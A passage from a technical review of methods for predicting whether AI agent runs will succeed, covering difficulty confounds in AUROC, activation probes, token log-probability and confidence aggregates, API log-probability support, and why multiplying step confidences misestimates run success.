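Comparing different models' runs on the same task introduces a different confound. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified issues once. Among runs of the same issue, predictors that used the run up to step 20 had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.61, while a score based only on which model was running had an AUROC of 0.72. When the weaker of two models had solved the issue and the stronger had failed, the predictors' AUROC fell to 0.42, below chance. The predictors were apparently detecting which model was running, although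 they were not given its name.

### Step number and length as baselines

If an agent states its confidence at every step, that confidence can also appear to predict success simply because it falls as the run goes on. Failed runs are often longer, since an agent that succeeds can stop. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds after 3 steps and another fails after 30. Comparing every step of one with every step of the other gives 90 pairs. A score equal to minus the step number has an AUROC of 0.95 on these pairs, although at any given step it is the same for both attempts.

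Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured the effect with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Pooled over all steps, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.740, while the step number alone had 0.817. Among attempts at the same task, the step number still had the higher AUROC, at 0.750 compared with 0.651 for stated confidence.

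Depth-matched within-task AUROC removes it by comparing confidences only when they come from the same step of the same task:

$$A_{\text{depth}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(u,t)\in C} A_{u,t}$$

The set $C$ contains every combination of task $u$ and step $t$ that at least one successful and one failed attempt reached, and $A_{u,t}$ is the AUROC of the confidences given there. The step number scores exactly 0.5 on this measure. Hathidara's untrained agent scored 0.633, with a 95% interval from 0.565 to 0.715, so its stated confidence contained some information about the attempt. The interval is wide because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both outcomes. Training the agent's confidence on run outcomes raised the pooled figure but did not detectably raise the depth-matched one on this benchmark.

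EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues make one estimate per run, after a fixed number of turns, so they already compare runs at the same depth. Some evaluators instead measure the signal at a fraction of the run's final length, such as 25%. The final length isn't known while the run is still going, and this method can leak it into the estimate. The excerpt covers 3 steps of a 12-step run and 20 steps of an 80-step run, so its size reveals how long the run will last.

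The study measured this leak with a rebuilt version of Automata, a published failure predictor that turns each run into a sequence of abstract states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of each run's final length, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also uses fractional checkpoints, measuring uncertainty at eleven points from 0% to 100% of each run. This kind of leak would tend to make early uncertainty look more predictive than it is, so it does not undermine that paper's conclusion that early uncertainty is a poor predictor. The reading at 100% is unaffected because the length is known by then.

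### What monitors detect in the first turns

The study's reference point is a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by the failure rate of its unit. For the pooled figure, the oracle leaves out the run it is scoring, so that the run's own outcome doesn't affect its score. Bulut shows that doing the same within a task would rank every failure above every success. On django-10914, where nine of ten attempts succeeded, each successful attempt would get the success rate of the other nine runs, 8/9, and the failed attempt would get 9/9. For the within-task figure, the oracle therefore uses the unit's ordinary average, which gives all of the unit's runs the same score and a result of 0.5.

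On the SWE-agent runs, the oracle's pooled AUROC was 0.945, slightly above the 0.85 to 0.94 often reported for published failure predictors. The oracle uses the outcomes of other attempts, which a user facing a new task doesn't have. Predictions from only the issue text and repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench, so difficulty was much harder to predict in advance. On LiveClawBench, the creators' difficulty labels plus the domain gave 0.826. Predictors that used the beginning of the run reached only 0.732 to 0.752 there, and 0.498 to 0.542 within task.

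EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues built those predictors by training logistic regression and boosted decision trees on features of the first turns, such as message lengths, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the text itself. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The results on SWE-agent were as follows.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
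| Difficulty oracle, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The later rows cover fewer runs because many had ended by then, but this does not explain the improvement up to turn ten. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, however, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

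Two existing systems did no better early on. The rebuilt Automata had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to its developers' published 0.799, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was only 0.507. EarlyEval, a released system for ending evaluation runs early, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500 at that point and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

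Activations could contain information that never appears in the text, so the study also tested linear probes on Laguna and Qwen during the first ten turns. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination of layer and turn was distinguishable from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 on Qwen. The probes did recover other information from the same activations, including the repository (AUROC up to 1.00) and the length of the run so far. A baseline using only token position, its logarithm and the turn count had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best Laguna probe at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503.

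To check that the method could find a signal, the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe scored 1.000. With random noise or shuffled labels, it stayed near chance. They also calculated the smallest effect they could detect 80% of the time. For Laguna, this was about 2.8 times the standard error of 0.0193, or 0.054, so they would probably have detected a true within-task AUROC of 0.56 but might have missed one of 0.53. To save memory, they left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced Laguna's mixed-outcome tasks from 203 to 142, so the result covers only its shorter runs.

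*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports contrasting figures, with probe AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round for two small models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. These AUROCs are calculated across all episodes still running at that round, so differences in task difficulty could produce them, although nobody has shown that they do.

Failures of stronger models were harder to predict. Across LiveClawBench's 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These values are imprecise because the benchmark has only about three attempts per task and 1,000 same-unit pairs in total, or about 60 per model. With so few pairs, an uninformative score's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.08. SWE-agent has far more pairs and shows a similar trend, with AUROC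 at turn ten falling from 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The models differ in more than capability, so the cause of the trend is unknown.

### The same confound in reasoning traces

Bulut found the same pattern a month earlier in models that reason at length about one question without acting in an environment. He took 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems and scored each answer by whether the model's other attempts at the problem were correct. 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This crude measure of difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on probes report.

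Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts correctness from the first four tokens of the reasoning, using a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original paper's result. Among attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. This within-problem score was also indistinguishable from chance at all nine later positions he tested, up to token 512. The pooled score fell to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut attributes this to early activations still carrying information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

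Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training a new probe, so that it could not rely on recognising the problem. The probe still found a small signal about the attempt, scoring 0.556 within problems at token 32. Most of the early signal came from three of the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome, and those three contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered almost without reasoning. Bulut used a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

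Token probabilities show a milder version of the pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, using five models on maths and science questions. Every measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The signal for difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker signal for correctness appeared mostly near the end.

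### Which decisions need run-level information

A monitor's practical value depends on what its user does after an alarm. Shi and Assunção distinguish three causes of failure, which call for different responses. A hard issue calls for stopping or asking a person, a weak model for switching to a stronger one, and a bad run for trying again. In the Django example, nine of the ten failures were on the hard task, where a retry works one time in ten. An alarm based on difficulty would miss the tenth failure, which was on the easy task, where a retry works nine times in ten.

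In repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 coding issues, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. A good run-level monitor could detect many of these differences between runs if they are already visible when it makes its estimate. Some may come from chance events later in the run, which no early estimate could anticipate.

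EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested the value of both kinds of information by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Each policy repeatedly chose an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget. The aim was to solve as many tasks as possible. With 2 million tokens, taking Qwen's tasks in turn solved 53 on average. An adaptive policy that started from Laguna's success rates and updated them after each attempt solved 162, and a policy that knew Qwen's own success rates exactly solved 173. Starting from another model's rates works only if similar tasks are hard for both models, as they were for these two (correlation 0.86). On SWE-rebench, starting from the SWE-agent collection's rates solved 46 tasks, compared with 52 when starting with none. All the policies that took token use into account relied on averages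 from the complete recordings, which a real user would not have at the start.

Stopping runs early didn't help. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, adding Automata's alarm at turn five to the adaptive policy lowered the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The researchers then simulated monitors of known quality to find out when stopping would help. A monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million, while the early monitors they had measured were between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no gain until the budget reached 25 million. A likely reason is that a policy on a tight budget already chooses easy tasks that use few tokens, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

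The thresholds apply to adding a stop rule to a policy that already allocates attempts well, on these benchmarks and budgets. They come from replays, so they do not cover a monitor that gives the agent a hint or asks a person for help. The evidence on early signals is also narrower than the number of runs suggests, because only tasks with both successful and failed runs count. Which tasks qualify depends on the number of attempts. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance of showing both outcomes in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. Most of the runs are also from coding tasks. On 10,832 customer-service runs from $\tau^2$-bench, the study found similar values of $w$ (0.02% to 0.16%) and a similarly high ceiling for difficulty alone, but that check did not include monitors that read the runs. The early signal in these data is weak but not absent, and features of complete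 Laguna runs reached 0.656 within task.

Task-level information is enough for many decisions, such as which tasks to attempt, which to give to a person, how many attempts to make and, when each task has a single run, which results to check first. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in the response to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. They got 79.5% of questions right, against 78.7% for a plain majority vote over 256 answers, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Task difficulty doesn't help in choosing among several attempts at one task, because it is the same for all of them. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) therefore reports only within-problem AUROC for that purpose, and many of the signals it tested stayed near 0.5 on the harder benchmarks.

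Most papers on agents publish only the pooled figure, so AUROC values in the following sections are pooled unless marked as within-task.

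## Token log-probabilities and simple ways to aggregate them

To score a run from its token log-probabilities, an evaluator first combines the values within each step and then combines the step scores. Two reasonable formulas for doing this can rank the same two runs in opposite orders.

### From tokens to a step score

Let $p_{t,i}$ be the probability that the model assigned to token $i$ of step $t$, given all the text before it. The token's log-probability is $\ell_{t,i} = \ln p_{t,i}$, which is 0 for a token with probability 1, about −0.01 for probability 0.99 and about −1.61 for probability 0.2. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

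Suppose two coding runs differ as follows. Run A has 200 tokens, all at 0.99 except one at 0.2, the token that chooses which file to edit. Run B has 20 tokens, all at 0.97. If each run counts as a single step with $n_t$ tokens, the usual scores are:

| Score | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | $S_t = \sum_i \ell_{t,i}$ | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| Product of probabilities | $e^{S_t}$ | 0.027 | 0.54 |
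| Length-normalized mean | $\bar\ell_t = S_t / n_t$ | −0.018 | −0.030 |
| Perplexity (lower is more confident) | $e^{-\bar\ell_t}$ | 1.018 | 1.031 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | $\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_i p_{t,i}$ | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Least likely token | $\min_i p_{t,i}$ | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Run A scores better on the three averages (length-normalized mean, perplexity and arithmetic mean), while run B scores better on the sum, the product and the least likely token. Perplexity and the length-normalized mean always rank runs in the same order because each is a monotonic function of the other. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the sum or mean of the log-probabilities with its sign reversed.

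Entropy uses the model's whole distribution $P_{t,i}$ over possible tokens, including those it did not choose:

$$H_{t,i} = -\sum_v P_{t,i}(v)\,\ln P_{t,i}(v)$$

The step score is usually the average of $H_{t,i}$ over the step's tokens. If the file name chosen in run A was one of five equally likely names, the entropy at that token is 1.61. If it had a probability of 0.2 and the only other name had 0.8, the entropy is only 0.50, even though the agent used the less likely name. The log-probability of the chosen token is the same in both cases.

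### From step scores to a run score

With a score $s_t$ for each of the $T$ steps, the simplest run scores are the mean, the minimum, the last step and the mean of the last $m$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad \min_t s_t, \qquad s_T, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} s_t$$

For scores that rise with uncertainty, such as perplexity and entropy, the maximum replaces the minimum. Oh and colleagues show that for any non-negative uncertainty score, the sum over steps is at least as large as the maximum, which is at least as large as any weighted average. A threshold chosen for one aggregate therefore can't be reused for another.

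Suppose run A has four steps of 50 tokens, with the file choice in the second, and run B has four steps of five tokens. The step scores $\bar\ell_t$, converted back to probabilities, are 0.990, 0.959, 0.990 and 0.990 for A and 0.970 for every step of B. B scores higher if we aggregate by the minimum, but A scores higher if we use the mean, the last step or the mean of the last two steps. The last-step score and the mean of the last two steps leave out the doubtful file choice.

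Averaging over steps can also give a different result from averaging over tokens. If run A were a 190-token step followed by a ten-token command containing the file name, the average over all tokens would still correspond to a per-token probability of 0.982. Averaging the two steps' mean log-probabilities with equal weight would give 0.914, which is lower than run B's 0.970.

### How length distorts the scores

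Even if run A had chosen its file with a probability of 0.99, its product would be only 0.13 because the run is long, still far below run B's 0.54. Most of the gap between their products is therefore due to length rather than the doubtful choice. Like the step number, a sum or product can predict failure merely by tracking length, so token count alone is a useful baseline.

Dividing by length creates the opposite problem, because a doubtful decision lowers the score less when more routine text surrounds it. One token with probability 0.2 among 19 with probability 0.99 gives a length-normalized score of 0.914. The same 0.2 token gives a score of 0.982 among 199 of the 0.99 tokens, and 0.989 among 1,999.

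The minimum token probability avoids this dilution but still depends on length, since a longer run has more chances to contain an unlikely token. If each token independently had a 1% chance of having a probability below 0.2, a 20-token run would contain such a token 18% of the time and a 200-token run 87% of the time.

### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure either how probable the text was under the model or how concentrated the model's predictions were. They can fail to reflect the run's chance of success for several reasons.

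Token probabilities can be low because an agent has several good options. If it could fix a bug equally well in two files, the model may give each a probability of 0.5, and the step will look uncertain although either choice would work. Oh et al. list this among their open problems, because high uncertainty at one step could mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that it has several valid actions. Token probabilities can also be high when the agent is wrong, for example when the model gives 0.99 to every token of a file path that doesn't exist.

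The scores don't reveal faults in tools either. If a search tool returns an empty list because its index is out of date, the model may conclude with high probability that the function it searched for is missing, which would be a reasonable conclusion from a wrong result. Lin and colleagues note that introspection on the model cannot estimate noise from tools and the environment.

One possible remedy is to score the observations too, by calculating the probability that the agent's model assigns to the text it receives. Oh and colleagues tried this on $\tau^2$-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. They compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the customer's messages, and the distributions differed markedly. A low-probability message may therefore show only that the customer model writes differently from the agent's model.

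They also tested how well the agent's own token probabilities predicted failure, averaging NLL and entropy over each run's actions. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, NLL had an AUROC of 0.60 on retail tasks and 0.62 on telecoms tasks. For the newer Kimi-K2.5, the AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.65. Entropy's AUROC was within 0.02 of NLL's in all four cases. The rank correlation with success was distinguishable from zero only for GPT-4.1's telecoms runs. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of its telecoms tasks, so its AUROC of 0.65 is based on very few failures.

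Averaging step by step also did not reveal failing runs as they developed. On the telecoms tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones. An agent may become more certain because it has learned something useful or because it has settled on a wrong explanation, and the average cannot distinguish the two.

### Which tokens to count

Bouchard and Chauhan leave the reasoning out of the score, so it doesn't vary with how the model words its thoughts. But the model may already have made its decision in the reasoning. Suppose it writes "I will edit auth.py" there, and the filename has a probability of 0.2. The command that follows copies the name and may have a probability of 0.99, so a score based only on the command doesn't reflect the earlier uncertainty.

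Most tokens in a tool call may be brackets, quotation marks and field names that the format requires. Suppose a call has 30 tokens, of which 27 are formatting tokens with probabilities of nearly 1 and three are values with probabilities of 0.5 each. The length-normalized score is 0.93 for the whole call but 0.5 for the values alone. An evaluator who knows the format can leave the formatting tokens out of the score.

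When an agent answers a question, its last message contains the answer, so the token probabilities there are relevant. A coding agent's last action, however, is often just a command to submit the patch, which the model may write with near certainty whether the patch is right or wrong. The step that produced the final edit is therefore a better candidate for a last-step score.

### Temperature and training change the probabilities

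The sampling temperature $\tau$ controls how random the model's choices are. (It is separate from temperature scaling, which recalibrates finished estimates.) It changes each token's probability from $p(v)$ to

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Software may report probabilities from before or after this adjustment, so an evaluator needs to know which before comparing scores. Temperature also affects which tokens the model picks. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the lowest token probability in a run can be low only if no token was likely at that point.

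Training can sharpen the distribution more permanently. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards the model for success and penalizes it for departing from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of action $a$, $r(a)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose two actions start with a probability of 0.5 each, the first leads to success 60% of the time and the second 30%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After ideal training, the first action has a probability of 0.95. The model has learned which action is better, but the run still fails 40% of the time when it takes that action. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and moves the probability closer to 1 without changing the action's success rate. Real training only approximates this, but the example shows why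 an evaluator should refit any threshold or recalibration map when the model changes.

### Group and tail confidence in reasoning traces

Some of the most developed aggregates come from work on reasoning traces, the long texts in which a model works through a single question. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf that uses these aggregates to choose among many attempts at the same problem. For each position $i$ it takes the $k$ most likely tokens and computes

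$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j)$$

A high value means high confidence, despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all of the probability, the others have large negated log-probabilities, which raise the average. With $k = 5$, five tokens with probability 0.2 each give 1.61, and one token at 0.96 with four at 0.01 gives 3.69. The value doesn't depend on which token the model wrote, so it cannot show that the sampler picked an unlikely one.

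The average of $C_i$ over the whole trace can hide a short stretch of low confidence. DeepConf also averages $C_i$ over overlapping windows, called groups, of, for example, 2,048 tokens. Lowest group confidence is the lowest of these averages, and bottom-10% confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth of them. Tail confidence is the mean of $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens, where a maths solution usually reaches its answer. On 30 problems from the maths tournament HMMT, with 4,096 traces each, the bottom-10% and tail measures separated correct from incorrect traces better than the overall average.

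Fu and colleagues then chose each problem's answer by a vote among 512 traces, weighted by confidence. Weighting by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with a plain majority vote. Keeping only the tenth of traces with the highest tail confidence raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, or about four more problems out of 30. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues name confident errors as a key limitation. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the gains, because the method compares only traces of the same problem. The gains alone do not show that local measures are better than the average, because Fu and colleagues filtered traces only by local measures.

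Lowest group confidence also works during generation. DeepConf generates 16 complete traces to set a confidence threshold for the problem, then stops any later trace when the confidence of its current window falls below that threshold. The strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete traces, with accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 7.8 points higher.

*Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the confidence cutoff to each problem instead of keeping a fixed share of traces. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidences of all the problem's traces and keeps the traces that belong to the higher-confidence curve. Across five benchmarks, this raised the DeepSeek model's average accuracy to 76.64%, from 74.75% with a filter that keeps half of the traces. Some wrong traces still had confidences as high as those of some correct ones. A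 further component computes the mean $C_i$ for each reasoning step and, when it drops well below its recent level, inserts text that prompts the model to reconsider. Adding this component raised the average to 77.24%.

Window length strongly affects how well bottom-10% confidence identifies correct traces, according to *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which also found that even the best length did worse than a learned score. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reduced the window from 2,048 tokens to 64 because its problems needed shorter solutions. Shorter windows also matter for agents, whose commands may be only a few dozen tokens long. All 200 tokens of run A would fit into DeepConf's original tail window, so the run's tail confidence would equal its overall average.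 Treating each step as its own group would keep the file choice separate from the other steps.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Many users of commercial models cannot compute any of these scores. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must remove the request for log-probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model's reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An agent that needs both reasoning and log-probabilities therefore cannot use these models. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, does not mention log-probabilities.

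For Google's models, the evidence comes from users on the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from those two models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer whose code had worked earlier posted an error message that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews did not support them. One user in that thread wrote that log-probabilities had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for calling Claude through OpenAI's software listed the log-probability field as ignored.

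An API that supports log-probabilities may not always return them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, company staff explained that the field is optional and can come back empty even when a developer has requested it. One user had seen this only with longer prompts. An agent's prompt grows during a run, so if that pattern is general, the missing values would be concentrated late in long runs.

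Interfaces that return only a few of the most likely tokens at each position also limit the choice of score. Those tokens may be enough to compute DeepConf's $C_i$ with a small $k$, but entropy requires the full distribution, so an evaluator can only approximate it. Anyone running an open model can save the full distribution or, as with activations, recompute it later from the recorded text. An evaluator can also run a closed agent's text through a different, open model, but this measures how likely the text is under the open model, which may be confident where the agent was uncertain.

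## Why step confidences cannot simply be multiplied

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, multiplying the step probabilities gives a twenty-step run a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of success. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, so a mistake at step 3 doesn't change the chance of a mistake at step 4. It also assumes that no mistake can be repaired, so one wrong step ruins the run.

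Let the step label $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ achieved its own local goal, such as finding the right file, and 0 otherwise. If no failure can be repaired, a run succeeds only when every step does, so $Y = \prod_t Y_t$. We keep the no-repair assumption for now and drop it later, because it makes the effect of dependence between steps easiest to see.

### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which one fair coin flip decides both steps of a run. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 for each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, so its true chance of success is 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

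The missing information is how the outcomes of the steps are correlated. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both steps succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,v_1 v_2, \qquad v_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$$

Here $v_t$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $t$. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, each $v_t$ is 0.3 and the probability that both steps succeed is $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.855$. For the same $p_1$ and $p_2$, changing $\rho$ can move this probability between 0.8, when no run fails at both steps, and 0.9, when the same runs fail at both.

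The range widens quickly with more steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the run's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the steps fail in the same 5% of runs, and 0% if each step fails in a different 5%. With more than two steps, even the correlations between all pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the run's success rate.

### The exact rule and the error of the shortcut

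A correct product does exist. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, the run's chance of success $R$ is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t, \qquad q_t = P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

Lin and colleagues call $q_t$ the survival factor and its complement, $\lambda_t = 1 - q_t$, the hazard, a term from survival statistics. When the coin makes both steps succeed or fail together, $q_1$ is 1/2 and $q_2$ is 1. When the coin makes one step succeed only if the other fails, $q_1$ is still 1/2 but $q_2$ is 0. The products, 1/2 and 0, are the correct probabilities that both steps succeed.

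The estimate of 36% is therefore exact if 95% is the success rate of steps that follow only correct steps. An evaluator who counts correct steps over whole runs instead measures the marginal success rate $p_t$, which includes steps taken after an error. If those steps fail more often, the marginal rate understates the survival factor. A survival factor of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would raise the twenty-step estimate from 36% to 54%.

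Lin and colleagues derive the exact error of multiplying marginal rates:

$$R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Bigr)(q_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Bigr)$$

Each term covers one step. It multiplies the chance of reaching step $k$ without a mistake, the gap between the survival factor and the marginal rate at that step, and the marginal rates of the steps that remain. Neither of the outer products can exceed 1, so the total error is at most the sum of the gaps, $\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$. The size of each gap is

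$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,v_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

where $R_{k-1}$ is the chance that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and a clean record up to that point. The factor $v_k$ is the standard deviation from the two-step formula. The square root grows as clean records become rarer, so the same correlation does more damage late in a run. In the example with $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the gap at step 2 is $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1/3 = 0.05$. The error is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, which is the difference between 0.855 and 0.81.

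The bound is of little use on long runs. For twenty steps with survival factors and marginal rates of 0.9, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Measuring the survival factors directly also gets harder as runs get longer. If every factor is 0.95, about 377 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without a mistake, and about 81 reach step 50. An evaluator with 1,000 labelled runs may do better to fit a calibrator to the outcomes of whole runs.

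### Overconfidence raises the product and dependence makes it too low

What people multiply in practice is usually the agent's own confidence $c_t$ at each step, not a measured success rate. The error of that product has two parts:

$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Bigl(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Bigr) - \Bigl(R - \prod_t p_t\Bigr)$$

Suppose an agent reports 0.95 confidence in every step but is right 90% of the time. Over twenty steps, its confidences multiply to 0.36 and its success rates to 0.12, so overconfidence inflates the estimate by 0.24. If steps tend to succeed or fail together, the true chance of success might be 0.25, which would cut the overestimate to 0.11. Because this clustering shrinks the overestimate, it can't explain a product that is far too high. Overconfidence in individual steps is the more likely cause.

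Multiplying also works if the step estimates already reflect the cause of the dependence. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each step succeeds independently 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones. Over all tasks, a step succeeds 70% of the time, but two steps both succeed 53% of the time, not the 49% obtained by multiplying 0.7 by 0.7. Using separate estimates for easy and hard tasks gives the correct products, 81% for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones.

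Lin and colleagues measured both errors with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They built chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The model answered the questions in each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, which made four conditions with 150 chains each.

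The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains when their step confidences were multiplied. Errors were detectably correlated in only one of four tests, the maths problems in a shared conversation, where the correlation was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). This is weak evidence because the analysis didn't correct for running four tests. In that condition, overconfidence raised the product by 0.468 and dependence raised the true success rate by 0.048, so the product overestimated success by about 0.42. A learned rule for combining the same four confidences removed most of the miscalibration without modelling dependence.

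The questions were unrelated, so one mistake could lead to another only through the shared conversation. An agent's steps are linked much more closely, since each one starts from the state left by the previous ones.

### Measured dependence in a household simulation

Lin and colleagues ran a test with real actions in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of 134 games, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 416. The simulation includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal from any state. By default, a step counted as correct if it did not increase the number of steps remaining.

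Easy games produce many correct steps and hard ones many wrong steps, which creates correlation even if no mistake causes another. The evaluation therefore compared repeated runs of the same game. This lowered Qwen's correlation between a step's success and having no earlier mistakes from 0.079 to 0.035, so a good part of the pooled correlation probably came from differences between games. Two other definitions of a correct step gave much higher correlations.

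| A step counts as correct if | Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the action is admissible in the current state | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it makes strict progress towards the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Even the weak dependence under the default definition adds up. Over 20 steps, the product of Qwen's step success rates was 0.490, while the real chance that every step succeeded was 0.622. The difference of 0.132 was within the bound of 0.233. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the real chance was 0.274, but the bound had grown to 0.757, which is too loose to be useful.

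These figures come from two small open models on one simulated benchmark, and they depend heavily on the definition of a correct step. The Llama sample is also missing three of its sixteen batches, which were discarded because the planner took too long. Still, both models show a positive correlation under both stricter definitions, which is much firmer evidence of dependence than the chained questions provide.

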